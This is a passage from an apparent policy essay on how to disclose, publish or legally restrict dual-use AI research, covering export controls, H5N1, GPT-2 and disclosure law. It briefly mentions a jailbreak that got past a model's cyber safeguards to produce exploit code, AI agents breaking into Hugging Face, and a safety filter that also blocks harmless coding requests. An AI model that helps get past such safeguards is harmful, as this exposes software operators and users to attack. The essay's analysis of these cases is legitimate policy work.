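Companies fear leaks and damage to their reputations. Testers may face legal trouble. For example, someone who prompts a model until it derives classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties, although the law on this is unsettled. As of June 2024, employees who wanted to warn officials had no specific legal protection, and independent researchers had no obvious office to contact.

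At the time, Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required companies to report certain test results to the Commerce Department. O'Brien and colleagues considered this system inadequate, partly because it relied on a legal power that earlier administrations had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. California and the European Union have enacted their own disclosure duties, but did not design them as the single national channel that the study proposes.

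O'Brien and colleagues propose a system called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. It borrows from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately so that it can be fixed before criminals learn of it. They want Congress to create an office, the coordinator, to receive reports about AI capabilities and pass them to "defenders". These include government agencies, AI companies and others who can reduce the danger, such as makers of synthetic DNA.

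Their main example would fit Project E. Partway through training, the developer's testers discover that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure's computer systems. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result while the developer strengthens its security against theft. Officials and the company then use the model to find weaknesses in power and water systems so operators can repair them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

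The example assumes every step goes well, and real cases would probably be messier. Defenders would have to fix the weaknesses before anyone else gained the capability, which would be much harder for a biological danger that requires a new vaccine. The definition of a dual-use capability is also vague, as many of the experts complained. Companies afraid of penalties might report everything, which would make the important reports hard to find, while others might report too little because they were unsure of their legal protection.

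The coordinator would not cost much. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that it would initially need about $8 million a year for a staff of 15 to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. They expect most early reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. A start-up like the one in Project D might therefore receive little attention at first, even if its protein model was more dangerous than a chatbot.

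They also recommend reporting deadlines, citing as a precedent a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious computer incidents to CISA within 72 hours of discovering them. Such a deadline works only if the company notices the problem. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face told the public.

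## When publishing dual-use AI research helps or harms

The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose would privately warn defenders about a dangerous capability. Publication reaches far more defenders, but it also reaches anyone who wants to do harm. Whether a paper or an open model makes people safer depends largely on whether defenders or attackers can do more with it.

### The case for openness

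Replicating a study often requires more than the published paper. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies regularly retire the models they sell through APIs. A scientist who relied on one may be unable to repeat her own experiment a year later. With open weights, she can keep a copy of the model. She can also do research that a company's safety filters would block, such as simulating how people behave online when some of them are abusive.

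Publication can also speed up defence. Once a new kind of attack is public, anyone can work on a filter or a fix, including people the discoverer would never have thought to contact.

Open release also benefits poorer institutions. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2, Meta's family of open models, would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Few university departments could pay that, but many could download the weights and adapt them. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' records on site.

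The last argument is about power. A company that keeps a model to itself alone decides what the model will and won't do for everyone who depends on it. A flaw in a widely used model also affects every product built on it, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws exposed huge numbers of computers with the same makers' chips. Open weights let people build alternatives, though they do little to reduce a few companies' dominance of chips and computing power.

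### The case for restraint

Criminals can download an open model as easily as hospitals can. A company that sells access can try to spot dangerous customers and cut them off. By default, the developer of an open model doesn't see how people use it. The developer also can't recall existing copies, as Kapoor and colleagues accept, though they broadly favor openness.

A public warning also helps only if somebody can act on it. A defence may take years to develop, or may cost so much that few people adopt it. For some dangers no good defence exists. Scientists have known about HIV for decades and still have no vaccine.

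### Comparing attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to compare these effects. Scholars of international relations use "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending, for example after the invention of the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to a piece of knowledge. Their method comes down to five steps:

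1. Work out whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If they would, publication adds little danger.
2. Work out whether attackers could use it. They would have to notice the research and understand it, and they may also need money, equipment or skills that no paper can supply. Defensive research can help them too, since the design of a detector shows how to avoid it.
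3. Apply the same two tests to defenders. A large technology company with hundreds of AI researchers may learn nothing new from the paper.
4. Judge whether defenders could turn the knowledge into protection. This depends on how many people would work on the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.
5. Repeat the comparison for each form of release, such as a paper without code, code without weights, or a private warning followed by publication.

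Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not skilled enough to have found it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what the developer releases. A new idea mainly helps strong researchers who were already close to finding it. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

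Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would exclude the common argument that another team would soon publish the same thing, because every team in the field could use it.

The framework supports the private warning that O'Brien and colleagues recommend when a new model can attack critical infrastructure. Skilled government hackers may already know how to carry out such attacks, but ordinary criminals probably don't, so a detailed paper would mainly help the criminals. Operators might also need months to install a fix.

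### Why software flaws are a poor guide

AI researchers took much of their thinking about disclosure from computer security, where openness has a good record. A software maker who is warned of a flaw can often write a patch within weeks, and millions of computers then install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

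Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with a system that had no master key. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.

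Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the master-key problem because it exploits ordinary social habits, which can't be patched. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people trust a voice they recognise. If people learned to distrust all calls, they would distrust genuine ones too.

Automatic detection is the usual defense against AI-generated fakes, but it has two weaknesses. An attacker can run fake articles through the detector and send out only those that pass. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, tried this and found the remaining articles harder to catch, at least until the detector had trained on many of them. Detection may also be impractical. To find cloned voices, a phone company might have to monitor everybody's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people as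 fake.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They relied on examples, not measurements, and wrote before chatbots became common. "AI research" is also too broad a category for one answer. The computer-security approach fits fairly well when a model's main danger is that it finds flaws in software, because patches can prevent much of the harm as long as somebody still maintains the software. It fits badly when a model can design biological viruses.

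### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody uses a certain AI method in an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million a year.

Publishing the method raises the chance of an attack by a fraction *a*, because more people learn how to carry one out. It also cuts the damage by a fraction *d*, because defenders prepare. The expected harm becomes:

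$20 million × (1 + *a*) × (1 − *d*)

Publication therefore reduces expected harm only if (1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) is below 1, which means *d* must exceed *a*/(1 + *a*). If *a* is 0.5, the chance of an attack rises from 2% to 3%, and *d* must exceed one third to make up for it.

| Increase in the chance of attack (*a*) | New chance per year | Cut in damage needed to break even (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 9% |
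| 0.5 | 3% | 33% |
| 1 | 4% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 80% |

If publication makes an attack five times as likely, as in the last row, defenders have to prevent four fifths of the damage to keep the expected damage from rising. A software patch can sometimes do that, but warning the public about fake voices is unlikely to work nearly as well.

So far the example leaves out the value of the science. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *d* is only 0.2. Publication then raises expected harm by $4 million a year, to $24 million. It may still be worthwhile if the research brings benefits, such as better medicines, worth more than the added harm. Keeping the benefit as a separate term makes this trade-off visible. Arguing that a paper is valuable does not show that it is safe, and the patients who gain may not be the people who bear the risk.

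The formula also ignores time. If *a* and *d* are both 0.5, publication eventually lowers expected harm to $15 million a year. But if defenders need two years to prepare, expected harm is $30 million in each of those years, and the five-year total is $105 million, compared with $100 million without publication. If they need only one year, the total is $90 million. Warning defenders a few months before publication can therefore determine whether publishing raises or lowers total harm.

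Nobody knows the true values of *a* and *d* for a new AI capability, and an open release can't be undone if the estimates are wrong. Averaging also gives frequent small frauds and a very unlikely pandemic equal weight if their expected harms match, though most people would take far more care to prevent the pandemic. The example covers one deliberate attack method, so it leaves out accidents and effects such as an arms race between countries. It also treats each publication separately, although several harmless-looking papers can be dangerous together.

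### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. For example, a model's explanation of how a virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states any assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. Those studies had not shown how much of the danger came from open models, though their conclusions about the danger could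 still be right.

They applied the test to two threats themselves and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open image model fine-tuned on one person's photographs makes them easy for anyone to produce, and some of these models run on a phone. Closed models have guardrails against this use, but users can easily remove the guardrails from open models.

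These judgements date from February 2024, and the one on software flaws needs redoing because the models that Kapoor and colleagues had in mind were much weaker than those behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in doesn't show that the original judgement was wrong, since those agents weren't running on an open model.

The main objection to marginal risk is that small steps add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten successive models is 5% riskier than the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its addition small, yet after the tenth model the risk is 63% higher than at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the same image. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons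 with standard tools such as web search, but rejects comparisons with every model already available, because some of those models are themselves dangerous.

Competition makes the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies may count the models they expect from competitors, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. It also recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

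Measuring risk from a fixed starting point would reveal the gradual rise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert opinion, and then estimates how much risk the models add. Against this baseline, the increase by the tenth model in the example would be the full 63%. The method is harder to apply to a danger such as losing control of an AI system, because that danger has no history from before AI.

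Comparing a model with current tools is still useful for deciding whether to withhold it, because withholding it protects almost nobody if an equally capable model is already free to download. A regulator who wants to know whether the overall risk has grown too high also needs a comparison with the fixed starting point. Many developers make neither comparison. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day is not enough, because users may later remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model.

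### The H5N1 papers, 2011–2012

In autumn 2011, *Science* and *Nature* each had a submitted paper that many scientists thought too dangerous to publish. The *Science* paper came from Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and the *Nature* paper came from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin. Both teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person.

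The government, which had funded both studies through NIH, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, in a vote that *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes as unanimous. NIH (2012) explained that people who wished to do harm might otherwise replicate the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the board had no legal power over publication. The government could only ask the journals, and CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called its request unprecedented.

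In January 2012 the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting ended with a call for full publication, and the US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts. In March the board reversed its position. Its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

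NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides, which correspond closely to steps in Shevlane and Dafoe's later framework. The majority thought an attacker could do little with the papers in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought health officials could use the mutations to recognise dangerous strains in birds and choose vaccines. The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently and believed the altered virus might be as lethal as the original. They also doubted that defenders could use the information soon, since existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

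The reversal also had a practical reason. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction was unworkable because no good international system existed for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the task. Full publication was therefore the only way to get the details to health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks.

The heads of NIH and the health department endorsed full publication in April, as *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

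The promised benefits remain in dispute. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes critics' arguments that a natural pandemic strain may differ from the laboratory strains, and that surveillance is too weak to catch it in time. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the benefits had "yet to materialize" five years after publication. GAO's 2026 report found the question still unsettled. This evidence supports the dissenters' doubts about how quickly defenders would benefit, but it does not settle the more important disagreement about whether attackers could have used the papers.

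### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI faced a similar choice with no advisory board, federal grant or journal involved. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write text plausible enough to pass as human. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news articles. OpenAI therefore withheld the weights of the larger versions and made the model available in steps, which it called staged release. It described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security.

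Shevlane and Dafoe show that the critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his team released one, he accepted that there were dangers but argued for more openness so that researchers could study them. The University of Washington team behind Grover published the model's code, gave the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights publicly several months later.

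Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same and that withholding the weights was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, complained that OpenAI was delaying release for months, while researchers who find software flaws often wait only about one month to disclose them.

The students did show that the delay could not stop a skilled and determined person. But a spammer without their skills could not have rebuilt the model, and once they published theirs, he no longer needed to. The comparison with software flaws is weaker. Delaying disclosure of a flaw by a month is often enough because a company can write a patch in that time, but no company can fix people's habit of believing what they read.

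OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. The lack of an obvious disaster afterwards could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that the delay gave people time to adjust. The more lasting problem is that OpenAI made the decision alone. The H5N1 board published its vote and its dissenters' reasons, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of why it held GPT-2 back.

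### Safety and openness as excuses

A company can say that publication would be dangerous when it wants to protect a commercial secret, or that science depends on openness when it wants to avoid a review. Either statement may be sincere, and the company may have both a good reason and a selfish one.

The commercial reason for secrecy may be getting stronger. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for disclosing the invention. Patent offices and courts have been reluctant to recognise an AI system as an inventor, so a discovery made mostly by AI may be impossible to patent. A company that can't get a patent may keep the discovery as a trade secret instead. It could then justify the secrecy by saying the discovery was too dangerous to publish, even though it had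 already decided to withhold it for commercial reasons.

Outsiders can't read a company's motives, but they can compare its stated reason with its behaviour.

| Stated reason | Evidence that supports it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Publishing this would be dangerous" | The company withholds only what an attacker would need, shows the full result to a government evaluator, and names the conditions for later publication | It also withholds harmless facts or unfavourable comparisons, shows the result to nobody, or sells the same capability to almost anyone |
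| "Science needs this to be open" | The company tests the model before release, including after fine-tuning, and publishes the tests along with its data and methods | It releases the weights with little documentation, refuses even a short confidential check, or hurries the release out before a review begins |

None of these signs is conclusive. A start-up like the one in Project D might refuse to show its model to an evaluator because it fears leaks, and a small research institute might publish few tests because it can't afford them. Dated internal documents would be better evidence. If the company's safety staff wrote a risk assessment before the commercial managers asked for secrecy, the safety reason is much more believable.

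Suppose a company keeps a training method secret because it could help criminals, and a rival then publishes the same method. After that, publishing it again is much less dangerous. If the company still refuses, its reason is probably commercial. That reason may be legitimate, but it deserves less deference from a regulator than a safety reason would.

Openness also needs scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues stress that people can learn little from weights alone about the training data, the working conditions of the people who prepared it, or the model's effects on society. Meta built its reputation in AI on open weights, but its transparency score fell sharply in 2025.

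### When AI systems do the research

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "AI scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out research with little human supervision. Making a dangerous pathogen has always required practical laboratory skill, which people learn from other people and which written instructions don't convey well. They worry that AI scientists will weaken this safeguard. An AI scientist connected to an automated laboratory could supply some of that skill to someone without training. In one experiment, researchers reversed the objective of a model designed to find medicines, and it produced designs for lethal compounds.

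Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that general-purpose language models added only slightly to the biological risk already posed by web searches. Those results are now too old to be reassuring, although few people have access to an automated laboratory.

AI systems that can do scientific research would change Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison in two opposing ways. Publishing a paper becomes more dangerous if a novice can give it to a system that carries out the method. But withholding the paper protects very little if the novice can ask the system to discover the method from scratch, and the important decision is then who may use the system.

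Defenders would have AI scientists too, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that broad access might speed up the search for countermeasures. But they argue that AI makes ideas easier to produce much faster than it makes them easier to test. A vaccine designed in an afternoon still needs clinical trials, while an attacker doesn't have to prove anything is safe. In the worked example, *a* would rise at once and *d* would rise years later.

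The defensive argument is also harder to make for AI-designed viruses. The H5N1 researchers could argue that nature might produce the same virus, so the world needed to prepare. Under a 2013 rule that Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, the health department would fund certain flu experiments only if the virus could arise naturally. A virus that only a computer would have designed fails this test. Publishing the design would mainly help people prepare for a threat that the research had created.

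Jimenez and colleagues put dual-use risk first among six problems that institutions must solve. They want developers to restrict dangerous capabilities, have specialists test the system by attacking it before deployment, and require a person's approval at set points in physical experiments. These checks apply before there is anything to publish, which is sensible because journals could hardly judge the dangers of every AI-written paper the way the H5N1 board judged those of two papers.

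Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting sensitive work to vetted institutions, which would use AI scientists through a monitored online service. They work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity, and their proposal could make companies like Google gatekeepers. They acknowledge that restricting access concentrates power, and they warn that if countries keep their research to themselves, scientists will waste money repeating each other's failed experiments.

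Enforcing the limits would rely on controlling computing power, because advanced AI scientists need a lot of it and computers are harder to copy than software. That could work for the largest systems, but it would work less well for specialised biological models, some of which are very cheap to train.

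## Ways to limit who sees research: legal powers and controlled access

American officials can restrict some scientific results using a handful of older powers, which Congress created mainly for weapons, patents and nuclear material. Some of these powers apply regardless of who paid for the research, but no single law lets officials restrict scientific results in general. A developer can also restrict its own results through controlled access, which means sharing a model, dataset or finding only with people it has vetted, or only in stages.

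Classification, the government's usual way of keeping information secret, does little to restrict access to private research. Under the executive order on classified information, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government. The protein model in Project D meets none of these conditions.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. A company may need a licence to send a controlled item abroad. It may also need one to share controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the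 example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian, which the law treats as an export to Canada.

The regulations do not cover published information. BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology or software once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, through an open subscription or on a public website. A neighbouring section exempts the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

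As a result, a developer can take a model outside the regulations by making it public. The institute in Project C does this when it posts its genome model's weights. If the start-up in Project D had a controlled model, it would have to consider export law each time it hired a foreign scientist. The exemption protects ordinary science, but it prevents export control from serving as a check before an open release.

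The government could narrow the exemption, as it already has for some computer files that a machine can use to make a gun. Those files stay under the regulations even when somebody posts them online. The government could conceivably make a similar exception for dangerous biological models, though this would raise the free-speech problems described below.

The regulations briefly listed AI models themselves. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, but left out open weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded it and removed the entry for model weights. The new rule addresses remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS,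 2026).

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Commerce has used export law against a particular AI model without any listing. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic took both offline three days later.

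The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to deny access to both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

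Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and had used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute that followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known.

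*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, when it had a strong interest in redeploying its product.

#### The legal authority

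The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often sent such letters to firms selling chip equipment to China, but the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, and on a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also applied to Canadians and Britons.

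It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A Fable customer never receives the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and has said that being able to access a technology does not by itself count as its release.

Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review replies by comparing this to ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

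Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a model's individual answer would be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. This theory fits the regulations better, but the letter named whole models. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to foreign remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such access.

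The exemption for published software looks like a weak defence for Anthropic, because the company sold access to the model's answers and never made the model itself public. Harvard Law Review, however, considers the defence plausible.

#### Why the model returned

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had also promised to address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious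 activity.

The agreement left the legal question open. Another company had sued over the order on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, and it is unconfirmed whether a court has ruled. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which cites Reuters. Fortune (2026) describes a possible further shutdown as a risk to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

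The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees may be the most important part of the order for research that takes no federal money. A similar letter could stop much of Project E's staff from using a model the company had not yet released. Very few other American powers could do this. The theory behind such a letter would also be stronger for employees who handle the weights directly, since Harvard Law Review accepts that handling them probably counts as releasing technology.

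However, officials can send such a letter only if they know about the model, and they may never learn of an unreleased one. The order also was not based on a published standard. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that ten days earlier the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

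### When export law blocks safety testing

Export controls can also obstruct tests of whether a model is dangerous. To find out whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer asks specialists to try to get such help from it and record the results. Many of the best specialists are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the specialists' prompts, the model's answers and the final report may all contain controlled information, so sharing any of them with a British colleague in San Francisco could require a licence.

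The exemption for published information often doesn't cover these test results, because developers keep them confidential. A model trained entirely on public data can also combine facts in a way nobody has published.

A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a company can delay the release, use only American testers and accept a worse test, or go ahead without a licence and risk civil and criminal penalties.

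The difficulty depends on which regulations apply. The Commerce Department's rules allow companies to share many kinds of biological information with citizens of Australia Group countries without a licence. The Australia Group is a 43-nation arrangement against chemical and biological weapons that includes most Western allies. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover agents designed or modified for military use, are much stricter, and their exemptions for close allies do not cover controlled information on biological agents. But both departments can approve repeated transfers to named people for several years, so a company that plans ahead does not have to apply before every test.

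Bloomfield and colleagues want both departments to confirm that genuine safety tests are lawful, answer licence requests by a guaranteed deadline, and create narrow exemptions for approved testing organisations. In return, those organisations would screen their staff and keep records for audits. It is unconfirmed whether either department has made these changes.

The legal analysis is convincing, but the article gives no example of a company abandoning a test because of export law. OpenAI complained of "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in a submission to the White House in October 2025, though developers also have a commercial interest in lighter rules. The law also creates a reason to test, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer may be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users.

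The Fable order produced a similar problem. Rozenshtein warns that a control on a model's weights could exclude some of the researchers a company needs to repair its safeguards.

### Patents and nuclear secrets

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventors as well as government contractors. When a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation for the damage the order causes. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison.

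In 1978 the office issued such an order to Carl Nicolai, a private inventor in Seattle who had helped design a voice scrambler for radios and telephones. It withdrew the order after a public outcry.

An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. The start-up in Project D already relies on trade secrecy instead.

The Atomic Energy Act has no such gap. It defines "restricted data" to include all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, regardless of who produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers therefore describe such information as "born secret". A physicist with no government job, grant or security clearance could in theory create restricted data at home, and an AI model might also create it during testing.

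The government used the Act in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge granted a temporary ban, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published the article. No higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

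Congress has not created an equivalent category for biology, so if a company discovers how to make a virus more dangerous, the law does not automatically make that discovery secret.

| Power | What it can restrict | How private AI research can fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it | The government has no part in the work |
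| Export controls | Sharing controlled technology or software with foreigners | The developer publishes the results |
| Patent secrecy orders | Inventions described in a patent application | The company doesn't apply for a patent |
| Restricted data | Information on nuclear weapons and materials, whoever produces it | The work has nothing to do with nuclear technology |

### Directive 189

A Cold War policy favours openness for research that the government funds. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning from American science. According to Physics Today, they used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences attended by foreigners. A study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, then found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but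 little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

President Reagan responded with *National Security Decision Directive 189* (1985). It says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify the work. Agencies should consider whether to classify research before they award a grant, so that scientists know the terms when they accept it. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001.

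The directive still allows agencies to review research in progress for possible classification, a provision Physics Today describes as a loophole. It also leaves in place restrictions in existing statutes, such as export law.

The directive helps explain why the government could only ask journals to cut details from the H5N1 papers, since NIH had not classified either study. At least for unclassified work on a federal grant, a university could also cite the directive against the statement in the July 2026 policy that institutions "will avoid public release" of information that compromises national security. But a president can replace a directive without asking Congress, so it is a weaker protection than a statute.

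The directive gives companies no direct protection. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. It also covers only federally funded work, which excludes the foundation-funded study in Project B. Researchers without federal money have to rely on the First Amendment instead.

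### Free speech and *Bernstein*

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* extended this suspicion to computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, had designed an encryption method and wanted to publish a paper on it along with the source code, the instructions programmers write and read. The government told him he needed an export licence, because it then controlled encryption software much as it controlled weapons. He sued in 1995.

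A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one, in 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for prompt court review. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for operating a computer, and that the government could regulate it as one.

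The decision is a weaker precedent than people often think, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the rehearing never took place. That year, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it also accepted that the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does.

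For AI research, the strength of the free-speech argument probably depends on what the developer wants to release. A preprint is ordinary speech, and a ban on it would be very hard to defend. Training code resembles Bernstein's program. Model weights are a more doubtful case, because people run them on a computer and almost never read them to learn the developer's ideas. A court might still protect them, since researchers study weights to understand how models work.

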